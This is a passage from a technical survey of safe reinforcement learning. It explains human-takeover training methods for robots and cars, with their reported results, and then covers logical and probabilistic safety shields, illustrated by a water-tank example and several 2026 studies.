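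Predictive Preference Learning, the method of Cai and colleagues, applies the correction to states that the agent has not reached yet. At each step of a takeover, the program asks what the agent would have done and predicts the next four states if the agent kept doing it. It then stores five comparisons, one for the present state and one for each predicted state, all with the same label: the person's action a_h is better than the agent's action a_n. For each comparison, the learner reduces the loss

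$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid s)\big)$$

where π is the policy, β is a positive constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the policy gives both actions the same probability, and it falls as the policy shifts towards the person's action. The learner also imitates the person in the states where they actually steered.

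The method assumes that the right response now will still be right a few steps later. A driver may need to steer left to avoid a parked car, but steering left two seconds later could take the car off the road. Looking further ahead covers more dangerous states but adds more wrong labels. Cai and colleagues got the best results looking four steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

They also derive a bound on how much worse than the person the agent can be:

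$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

J is the expected return of the person's policy π_h or the agent's policy π_n. ε measures the agent's error in learning the comparisons, δ_pref measures how many labels are wrong, and δ_dist measures how far the stored states differ from those the agent visits. A longer prediction raises δ_pref and lowers δ_dist. The bound explains this trade-off, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will drive as well as the person, because the full version has a further term that remains even when all three errors are zero.

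The four methods depend on different things being right:

| Method | What it learns from | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's action | The action itself |
| RLIF | The moment of the takeover | The timing |
| Proxy Value Propagation | The person's action over the agent's | The comparison |
| Predictive Preference Learning | The same comparison, also in predicted states | The comparison, now and a few steps later |

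HG-DAgger and Predictive Preference Learning use no task reward, so they are forms of imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. It adds the person's steps to the agent's experience and evaluates them using the task reward.

### What the person sees and holds

In Cai and colleagues' driving simulator, the person holds a game controller and sees a row of dots ahead of the car, marking where it is heading. The dots are red if the path leads to a collision and green if it is safe. During a takeover, blue dots show the path of the person's own steering.

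The preview covers ten steps, or one second, and the program refreshes it once a second. A crash at the far end of the path is one second away when it first appears, and the person has to notice it, judge it and move the stick in that time. An attentive driver may see trouble earlier by watching the road. Takeover studies rarely report reaction times, so the length of the preview is the closest figure available.

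The program makes the preview by running a copy of the simulator forward, which is impossible on a real road. Cai and colleagues also tried a simple geometric model of the car that treats all other traffic as stationary. When a program acted as the teacher, switching to this model lowered the agent's success rate only from 81% to 78%. The model would probably do worse in real traffic, where other vehicles' movements cause many of the dangers.

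Five university students tested the method. All had driving licences and experience of video games, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Each agent trained for 10,000 steps and then drove alone in situations it hadn't seen:

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
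| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Imitation of takeovers (IWR) | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO, a 2022 driving method | 6,300 | 11% |

The human drivers themselves succeeded in 95% of drives. One training run with the new method took 12 minutes. The person steered for about three and a half minutes and watched for the rest.

This lead could come partly from the preview and partly from the learning rule. When a program with the same takeover rule taught every agent, Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while Proxy Value Propagation reached 56% after 10,000. The learning rule therefore accounts for much of the lead. Cai and colleagues also claim that the preview makes supervision less tiring, but they counted steps and did not measure how tired or busy people felt.

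The experiment provides less evidence on safety. Cai and colleagues plot the cost of safety violations during training only for their own method. They report that their finished agent had a lower safety cost in test drives than one trained with Proxy Value Propagation, but this doesn't show which method was safer during training. A low number of human steps doesn't show that training was safe either, because a takeover can prevent a crash only if the person acts in time.

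People usually control a robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that they push and twist to move the gripper. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gave participants two camera views of a simulated arm, one of the whole workspace and one close to the gripper, and removed rotation from the controls, leaving three directions of movement and a command to open or close the gripper. The simpler controls made it easier to step in on time, but they rule out tasks in which the gripper has to turn. For two-armed robots, *Q-OIL* used a second pair of arms that copies the robot's movements while the robot works alone, so these arms are already in the right position when a person grabs them.

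A humanoid robot is much harder to take over. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a handover that needs two people. A supervisor spots a likely failure and pauses the robot. An operator wearing a motion-capture suit and a headset copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor then switches control to the operator. A filter smooths the first movements so that the joints don't jerk. This procedure works when the robot can wait, as when it is erasing a whiteboard, but not when it is losing its balance.

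### How good people's corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded how people behave when they take over control. Eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 trajectories and 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a reference agent for each task and used its value estimates to grade the corrections.

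Real people took over when the robot had stopped making progress, whereas many simulated humans in earlier research step in when its current action is bad. The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available, whether or not someone was intervening. But in the steps before a takeover, the robot's estimated value had stopped rising or had begun to fall.

In data held back for testing, a model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. However, only about one in six of the steps flagged by the stalled-progress model was a real intervention. The participants knew they should step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the pattern.

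Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps the robot would need to reach the goal afterwards by the number it would need after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. People's corrections scored poorly, averaging 3.16, while the demonstrations people recorded in advance averaged 1.91. In 83% of the stretches of human control, the robot made slower progress than the reference agent would have, and in 30% it ended further from the goal than it started.

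The person's action was better than the robot's less often than most methods assume. Depending on the participant, it had a higher estimated value in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. At the low end of that range, almost half the corrections replaced the robot's action with one whose estimated value was no higher.

The measure is a learned estimate that can be wrong about unusual positions, which is where people take over. It may also undervalue a good plan that differs from the reference agent's. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and finished policies often solved the same task differently, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides, and that both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. The step ratio also magnifies small delays near the goal, where an action that adds four steps when only two remain scores 3. The corrections were therefore probably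 better than their scores indicate, but these weaknesses are less likely to explain the gap between corrections and demonstrations, because both were scored with the same measure.

These results count against each assumption in the table of methods. HG-DAgger needs good actions, but people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations. RLIF needs people to take over soon after the mistake, but they waited until progress had stalled. The other two methods need the person's action to be better than the agent's, which it was only somewhat more than half the time. Predictive Preference Learning also copies each comparison to four further states, so it multiplies any wrong corrections. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an expert who always knows the best correction.

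However, a method can be useful even when its assumption is false. The students in the driving simulator produced a good agent in 12 minutes, perhaps because they were skilled drivers and steering around an obstacle is simpler than rescuing a failed grasp. In simulation, HG-DAgger was also competitive when a flawless program made the corrections, but it fell behind as the program got worse.

### Learning from corrections that may be wrong

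Teegavarapu and colleagues designed a method, Q-OIL, that treats a correction as a suggestion. Each step under human control earns a small bonus on top of the task reward, which makes the agent more likely to try what the person did. If the suggestion is bad, the task reward eventually outweighs the bonus. As takeovers become rarer, bonus steps make up less of the data and the bonus loses its influence.

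A simple bonus would teach the robot to get stuck and wait for help. Suppose the robot gets stuck, the person takes over, and the first human step earns a bonus of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning passes 0.45 back to the action that got the robot stuck. Q-OIL prevents this with two sets of value estimates. The first uses only the task reward, and the second adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future values from the first, so the bonus never reaches earlier steps. Without this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew. Proxy Value Propagation also passes high values backwards from corrected states, so it may have a similar problem, although Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the effect only for their own bonus.

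Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the baselines. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task and the 12,000 for the other. On a real robot arm with a single supervisor, Q-OIL reached success rates 10 to 50% higher than the baselines on three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort.

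The difference was largest for two-armed robots that started from a pretrained policy. One robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best baseline never completed the task. Q-OIL also needed 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36. In a pouring task, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the baseline.

Mo and colleagues let the learner decide how far to trust the person in each state. Their method pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength β between 0 and 1. For states where someone intervened, it trains β towards

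$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

where a is what the policy would do now. If the policy has overtaken the person, the difference is negative and the pull weakens. It doesn't disappear, however. A successful run earns a reward of only 1, so the difference should stay roughly between −1 and 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. Even this modest variation seems to matter. With β fixed at 0.5, the robot pressed a bell successfully 76% of the time, compared with 100% for the full method.

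A human operator supervised the training with a SpaceMouse. On a harder task, pushing a ball, the finished policy succeeded 70% of the time without help, compared with 46% for the best of five other methods. On the hardest task, moving a sandbag, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 66% for SILRI, a competing method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections.

Mo and colleagues then changed the sandbag task so that the operator only steered the robot away from danger and no longer moved it to a useful position. SILRI fell to 30%, while the new method fell to 52%. This matters for unskilled operators, because pulling a robot back from danger is probably easier than completing a difficult grasp. The test still used the same kind of operator, so it doesn't show how well a layperson would manage.

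*ROVE* reports that even skilled motion-capture operators often hesitate or pull the hand back when they start to take over a humanoid robot, while they adapt to its pose. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this behaviour and did worse than the policy it started from on both tasks in the study. The paper's method instead trains a value function that assigns higher values to the better recoveries in the data, then trains the policy to choose high-value actions more often. Over three rounds of takeovers and training, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster.

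*ROVE* also tested when a takeover should count as a failure. On the whiteboard task, a penalty at the start of the takeover, as in RLIF, led to 50% success, while a penalty after the operator had adapted led to 65% with otherwise identical settings. Each policy had 20 attempts, so the difference of three successes is weak evidence against penalising the start.

The people in these studies could take over without knowing formal logic or machine learning, but they had to know the task and the controls. Almost everyone whose background the studies describe had practised one or both. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a nurse could take over if she knows what a care robot should do but has never used a SpaceMouse.

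### Letting a program time the takeover

If people mostly step in because the robot has stalled, a program could watch for the same sign. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one. They began with recordings of successful and failed attempts and labelled each moment with its progress, from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at its end. Every moment of a failed attempt received 0. A model trained on these labels estimates the robot's progress V_t at each step, and the program calculates a risk

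$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

Here ε is the progress the robot should make per step, K is the number of recent steps counted, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.01, γ_r is 0.9, and the robot has been stuck at 0.3 progress for three steps. The risk is 0.7 × (0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081), or about 0.019. If the robot had gained 0.01 at every step, the risk would be 0. A brief dip while the gripper adjusts its hold adds little, so the program reacts mainly to a lasting stall.

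When the risk is high enough, the program searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar failure and picks a good state that the robot reached afterwards. A separate recovery policy, trained to imitate the recorded recoveries, then steers the robot towards that state.

Deng and colleagues compared this method with plain HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, that is only seven more successes in 100 attempts, so the reduction in human work is the more convincing result. The program may still react too early or too late if its progress estimates are wrong, and it can't recover well from kinds of failure that aren't in its memory. Deng and colleagues therefore keep a person in charge of rare and unsafe situations.

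The trigger in UniIntervene stays fixed while the robot improves, so it can intervene when the robot no longer needs help. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes a scheduler that keeps learning. The scheduler repeatedly chooses between three options: let the policy act, steer the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a short script of movements for the task. It loses some reward each time it calls for help. It must also let the policy act without help for set periods, which grow longer when the robot does well. Without these periods, the scheduler could keep choosing the reliable script and never collect evidence that the policy had become as good.

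Success averaged 90% over five real tasks, compared with 84% for both HIL-SERL and the first UniIntervene. Training took 18,000 to 82,000 steps, or 29 to 131 minutes. People controlled 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL. In the longest run, which taught the robot to move a ring, people were in control for about 24 seconds in more than two hours.

The figure of 0.77% understates how much help the robot received. Assistance controlled 56% of the steps, and nearly all of it came from the demonstration path and the script. When Lin and colleagues removed the script, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, because the robot hardly ever completed the task and so had almost nothing to learn from. The share of controlled steps also leaves out the work of writing the script and recording the demonstrations. The system therefore replaces much of the operator's work with a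 programmer's, which makes it less suitable for a domain expert who can't program.

The share of controlled steps is also hard to compare between studies. Both UniIntervene studies come largely from the same laboratory and include a whiteboard-wiping task with HIL-SERL as the baseline, yet the operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. Differences in the set-up or in the operators' habits may explain this gap. A method can appear to need little human control because its operator waits longer before taking over.

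With UniIntervene++, the remaining human takeovers happen mostly early in training, when the untrained policy may enter unsafe states. The program handles routine rescues and leaves emergencies to the person, so someone still has to watch the robot throughout, or at least be ready to act. The coding testers who approved commands became less likely to catch a dangerous one as the number of safe prompts grew. A supervisor who has to act for only a few seconds in two hours may have the same difficulty, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

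## Shields built from written safety rules

To set up a shield, a person writes down the safety rule and describes the environment before training starts. Takeovers, by contrast, require someone at or near the controls throughout training. Unlike a table of vetoes, a shield also covers dangerous actions that the agent has never tried.

### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy consumption depends on how full the tank is, but the exact relationship is unknown, so the agent has to learn it by trial and error.

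The designer knows more about the water. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and with it closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In LTL, the rule has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level}>0)\;\land\;G(\text{level}<100)\\
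&\land\;G\big((\text{open}\land X\,\text{close})\to(XX\,\text{close}\land XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
&\land\;G\big((\text{close}\land X\,\text{open})\to(XX\,\text{open}\land XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The arrow means "if ... then". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The last line is the same rule for opening.

Building the shield takes five steps:

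1. A program translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a state machine that reads the run step by step and moves to an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. For the valve, it only has to remember the current setting and whether the valve has held it for one second, two seconds or longer.
2. The designer supplies an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes how the water level can change after each action. The abstraction may include changes that never happen in reality, but it must not leave out any that can. It doesn't include the heater, because energy use has no bearing on the rule.
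3. The program combines the two automata into a game. In each turn, the environment player picks an observation, and then the system player picks an action. The system player loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state.
4. The program finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment player does. It starts with every state except the error state. It then removes each state in which some observation would leave the system player without an action that stays inside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
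5. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states (about 100 water levels for each of six valve states), and most of them are in the winning region.

Repeating step 4 lets the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The program works backwards from the accident to find the last safe moment to brake.

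### The tank's limits by hand

The safety automaton distinguishes only three ranges: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. The shield therefore has to keep the tank between 1 and 99 litres.

An agent that opens the valve can't close it again for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The agent may therefore open the valve only when the level is at 99 − 6 = 93 litres or less.

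If the agent closes the valve, nothing flows in for three seconds while up to 1 litre flows out each second, so the level can fall by 3 litres. The agent may therefore close the valve only when the tank holds at least 1 + 3 = 4 litres. If the valve is open below that level, the shield keeps it open.

| Action | Level now | Worst case, second by second | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 93 | 95, 97, 99 | allows |
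| Open | 94 | 96, 98, 100 | blocks |
| Close | 4 | 3, 2, 1 | allows |
| Close | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | blocks |

Both allowed actions leave the agent with a way to stay safe. At 99 litres it can close the valve, and the level can't rise further. At 1 litre it can open the valve, and the level can't fall because at least as much flows in as flows out.

The program reaches the limit of 4 litres by removing states. If the tank holds 1 litre and the valve has to stay closed for one more second, the tank may run dry, so the program removes that state. It then removes the state with 2 litres and two more seconds to wait, because this can lead to the first. Closing the valve at 3 litres can lead to this second state, so the shield blocks "close" at that level. The state with 3 litres and an open valve stays in the winning region, because the agent can leave the valve open.

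### Before or after the agent's choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with some actions missing. The learning algorithm has to accept a list that changes from step to step, which not every algorithm can do. The agent also needs to observe the shield's state, because the list depends on facts such as how long the valve has been open.

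A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. If several actions are safe, the designer has to decide how the shield picks one. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its preferred actions so that the shield can take the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists other options: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest value estimate.

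Replacing an action complicates learning. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The agent can record a penalty for "open", which teaches it to avoid that action, though it may still propose it again. Alternatively, the agent can credit "open" with the reward that the closed valve earned, but then it may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

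With either kind of learning, the shield has to stay in place after training to keep the policy safe, much as the Pong agent still needed its Blocker. The same probably holds for an agent trained with a pre-shield, because it never learned anything about the actions the shield removed.

### What minimum interference guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield has two properties. The first is correctness. If the abstraction is right, no run breaks the rule, and the agent always has at least one allowed action. The second is *minimum interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it could not safely allow it with the information it has. For every blocked action, some environment fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in that environment the action might lead to a violation whatever the agent did later.

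The shield interferes only as much as its abstraction requires, but it can still block actions that are safe in practice. Suppose the actual outflow never exceeds 0.5 litres per second. Closing the valve at 3 litres would then leave at least 1.5 litres after three seconds, but the shield blocks it because the designer specified a maximum of 1 litre per second. Measuring the outflow more accurately would let the designer lower that maximum and give the agent more freedom.

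An error in the other direction is dangerous. If a surge in the water pipe can push the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102, and the shield allows it. When an observation after such a surge contradicts the abstraction, the construction counts the game as won for the system player, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Every action is allowed in a won game, so a shield built exactly as described would block nothing from then on. A real plant would need an alarm or an automatic shutdown for this case.

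### Allowing a limited risk

Classical shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. Such a shield would never let the laundry robot cross a wet landing if it might slip. Probabilistic shields allow actions whose risk is low enough.

Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability that it eventually leads to a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards:

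$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from the next state s′. Suppose "forward" takes the robot to the door 98% of the time, where it is safe. The other 2% of the time, it slides to the top stair, where even the best policy leads to a violation half the time. The risk of "forward" is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the move, and one with a threshold of 0.001 blocks it.

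Once the robot is on the top stair, every action has a risk of at least 0.5, so none meets the threshold. The shield then falls back to the actions with the lowest risk. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids a separate fallback by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always passes. However, a relative threshold doesn't limit how dangerous an allowed action can be, because even the safest action may be very risky.

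### How small risks add up

If a threshold allows each action a 1% chance of disaster, an agent that takes 100 actions at that limit has about a 63% chance of disaster overall (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The definition of risk assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the present action, but the agent can take another 1% risk at the next step.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with three steps and a 20% limit on the chance of disaster over the whole run. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third step has a 10% chance of disaster whatever the agent does. If the agent takes the risky action at only one of the first two steps, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, so a shield that checks each step separately would allow it at both. But taking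 it at both raises the risk to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. To prevent this, the shield has to keep a record of whether the agent took the risky action at the first step.

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. This holds for single decisions, apart from the fallback cases, but not for whole runs unless the threshold is zero. To limit the risk over a whole run, a designer could use a much smaller threshold for each action. If a run has at most 100 decisions, and each may raise the lowest achievable risk by at most 0.01 percentage points, the total increase is at most 1 percentage point. But this limits every decision as though the agent would take a risk at all the others, so it can block far more actions than necessary.

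When the limit is zero, classical shields keep every run within it and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states in which no shield can do both.

A coin toss that sends the agent left or right can illustrate the proof. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action only on the left is within the limit, and so is one that chooses it only on the right, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always ends in disaster.

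Suppose the coin sends the agent left, and the agent proposes the fatal action. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield can't observe. If the shield allows the fatal action on both sides, the risk is 100%. The shield therefore has to block the action on at least one side, which interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield adds up the risks the agent has taken so far and treats the agent as if it would have acted safely in every situation it didn't reach. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. A *pessimistic* shield counts the worst case for those situations. It keeps every run within the limit, but in tests it gave the agent no more freedom than a classical shield did.

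A shield is *saturated* if it keeps every run within the limit and allowing any further policy would break that limit. A problem usually has several saturated shields. In the coin example, one allows the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right, so somebody has to decide which policy to favour.

Heck and colleagues gradually build towards a saturated shield. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, a program checks the choices that the shield blocked and allows them from the next episode onwards if the limit would still hold. The program must not make these changes during an episode. If it did so in the coin example, it would allow the fatal action on whichever side the agent had reached, and the total risk would be 100%.

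They tested the shields on a simulated delivery drone with a limit of 20% on the probability of reaching a bad state. The agent ignored safety and exceeded the limit when it flew without a shield:

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold for each action | 24% | 100% |
| Built gradually during operation | 16% | 54% |
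| Built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |

The per-action threshold had no effect here. But when the agent in the same simulation chose its actions at random, the shield with that threshold allowed 84% of actions at a risk of only 5%, while the shield built from recorded runs allowed 72%. A per-action threshold can therefore work well in a particular case, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on risk for the whole run. The new shields do, provided the designer has a complete and correct model of the environment.

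### What the person has to supply

A probabilistic shield needs five inputs. A classical shield needs the first four, since its threshold is always zero. The water tank shows how each can go wrong:

| Input | Example of a mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions | None of them mentions temperature | No rule can prevent scalding water |
| Labelling function | The sensor reads 2 litres too low | The agent may open the valve at 95 litres, and the level can reach 101 |
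| Model | The inflow can be 3 litres per second, not 2 | The level can reach 102 litres |
| Formula | The designer leaves out "XXX close" | The valve may reopen after two seconds instead of three |
| Threshold | The designer takes 1% per action to mean 1% per run | 100 actions can carry a risk of 63% |

Few people know enough to provide all of these inputs. A plant operator may know about pressure surges but not LTL, and a machine learning engineer may be able to write the labelling function without knowing how fast the water can flow.

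Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If an overcautious designer writes down a maximum outflow of 3 litres per second, then under that rule even an open valve can't reliably keep the tank from running dry. The starting state falls outside the winning region, and the program finds that no shield exists. If the designer underestimates the inflow, the program still builds a shield, and the mistake may stay hidden until the tank overflows.

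The program Tempest computes probabilistic shields, and Pranger and Könighofer know of no other tool that does. Users previously ran it from the command line, extracted a table from its output and wrote their own code to connect the table to a learning agent. Pranger and Könighofer have now released *Tempestpy*, a library for Python, the language most reinforcement learning researchers use.

The user gives Tempestpy a model and a property such as `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]`, which denotes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library calculates the risk of every action once, before training. The user then sets a threshold, such as 0.05, and adds a pre-shield or a post-shield to the training program with a few lines of code. If the model includes opponents, the library can assume they always do whatever is worst for the agent.

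The user still has to write the model in PRISM, a specialised language for probabilistic models. They also have to write a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's variables. This function does much the same job as a labelling function, and an error in it has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

Tempestpy removes these two tasks only for MiniGridSafe, a companion collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. For these worlds, a single command generates a PRISM model that matches the grid. The user doesn't need to read the model, but still chooses the property and the threshold.

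The library therefore mainly helps machine learning engineers who can program in Python but have no training in formal methods. They can now easily try out shields on a grid, but would still have to write a PRISM model for a real water tank. A plant operator who can't program needs as much help as before. Pranger and Könighofer tested the library by training agents with it, and did not observe how easily people could use it. Tempest also has to list every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems.

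### When the model is too large or unknown

A shield requires a model, although people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the model needs to cover only the part of the environment that matters for safety. The tank's shield, for example, works without any information about the heater. This argument is less helpful when the safety-relevant part is itself very large or poorly understood.

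Ordinary shields scale poorly because they require an analysis of every combination of state and action before training, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as agents are added. Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate risks during operation, and only for the next decision. In their example, a service robot drives along a factory corridor while a program examines the possible routes from the next junction, accounting for every position the other robots might have reached by then. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too risky.

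The program looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can miss later dangers. It also needs a model of how each of the other robots behaves, including the probability that the robot will choose each task. The method greatly reduces computation, but people must do most of the modelling.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which nobody knows the probabilities. A program tries every action many times in a simulator and counts the results. The simplest estimate of a probability is the observed frequency, but this can mislead. If the laundry robot crosses the wet landing 100 times without falling, a shield based on the observed frequency would treat the crossing as perfectly safe.

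Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use confidence intervals instead. After 100 crossings without a fall, a 95% interval for the probability of falling runs from 0 to 3.6%. After 10,000 such crossings, the upper end is about 0.04%. The intervals must all be correct simultaneously, so each has to be wider than it would be alone. With 1,000 intervals and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper end after 100 crossings would be about 10%. The shield assumes the worst combination of probabilities that the intervals allow, so it becomes less restrictive as more data narrows them.

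This shield also limits the risk of the whole run with a *violation budget*, which starts at the permitted risk. Each time the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the agent's remaining budget.

Under certain assumptions, including exact calculation of the risks, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits no unsafe policy and does not reduce the agent's reward. This is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent gives this shield more information. In the coin example, the agent has to divide its risk budget of 50% between the two sides before the toss. It can assign 100% to the left and nothing to the right, or the reverse. This advance commitment lets the shield allow either of the two policies within the limit.

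In experiments on three kinds of simulated task, including a version of Pac-Man, shields based on observed frequencies often broke the safety limit when data was scarce. The robust shields stayed within the limit, but the agent earned less reward until there was enough data. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each test of a policy lasted only 15 episodes, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof.

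The designer still needs some prior knowledge to use this method, because no number of safe crossings can prove that a fall is impossible. They have to know which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability of any possible transition.

The method also needs many samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used up to 20,000 for each state-action pair, so a problem with 1,000 pairs could require 20 million. Collecting them with a real robot would mean having it turn left beside the stairs thousands of times to measure how often it falls. A simulator avoids this, but the guarantee then holds in reality only if the simulator is accurate.

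*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does not use a transition model. It starts from an earlier type of shield that uses logical rules to estimate whether the next action is safe, such as whether it would move a car into a cell occupied by a pedestrian. That type of shield checks only one step ahead, so it may react too late if the car can't stop at once.

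Their agent chooses between *options*, longer pieces of behaviour such as "drive to the next junction on the left". A *safety critic*, a table or neural network trained on the agent's experience, estimates the probability that the agent can complete the whole option safely. If an option has three steps, each safe with probability 0.95, the option is safe with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The critic learns these probabilities from the one-step estimates along the routes the agent drives, so nobody has to describe how the environment works.

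The shield makes dangerous options less likely, but it doesn't block them or enforce a fixed limit on risk. It multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent would choose between two options with equal probability, and their estimated safety is 0.9 and 0.1. With the shield, it chooses the safer option 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time.

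Ascari and colleagues tested it on a simulated city map where the car repeated its previous move 30% of the time, regardless of what the agent chose. The agent committed 75% fewer violations than one with the one-step shield when its critic was trained alongside it, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained beforehand. The second figure probably leaves out violations that occurred while the program was collecting data for the critic. The experiments used ready-made options, correct rules and error-free sensors, so a person would still have to get the propositions, the labelling function and the rules right.

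## When shields speed up learning and when they do not

For example, an untrained agent in a corridor of ten cells might have two actions, "forward" and "wrong", and pick one at random with equal probability. It needs ten forward moves to get out, and the time this takes depends on what "wrong" does.

Suppose "wrong" sends the agent back to the start, so that it needs ten forward moves in a row. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps it takes to get n in a row. The agent first has to get n − 1 in a row and then take one more step. Half the time that step is wrong, and it has to start again:

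$$E_n=E_{n-1}+1+\tfrac12E_n,\quad\text{so}\quad E_n=2E_{n-1}+2$$

E₁ is 2, E₂ is 6, E₃ is 14, and E₁₀ is 2,046. The same corridor is much easier if "wrong" does less damage:

| What "wrong" does | Average steps to the exit |
|---|---|
| Sends the agent back to the start | 2,046 |
| Sends the agent back one cell | 110 |
| Wastes a step | 20 |
| Nothing, because a shield blocks it | 10 |

Blocking "wrong" makes the agent about 200 times faster in the first case but only twice as fast in the third, where "wrong" just wastes a step. A safety shield probably wouldn't block a wasted step, because it breaks no safety rule. Shields should therefore help most when unsafe actions also undo a lot of progress, for example when every crash ends the episode.

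The agent in this example never learns. A real agent chooses "wrong" less often as it gains experience, so a shield would save it fewer steps than in the example, and it would save most of them early in training.

### Faster learning in cars, tanks and mazes

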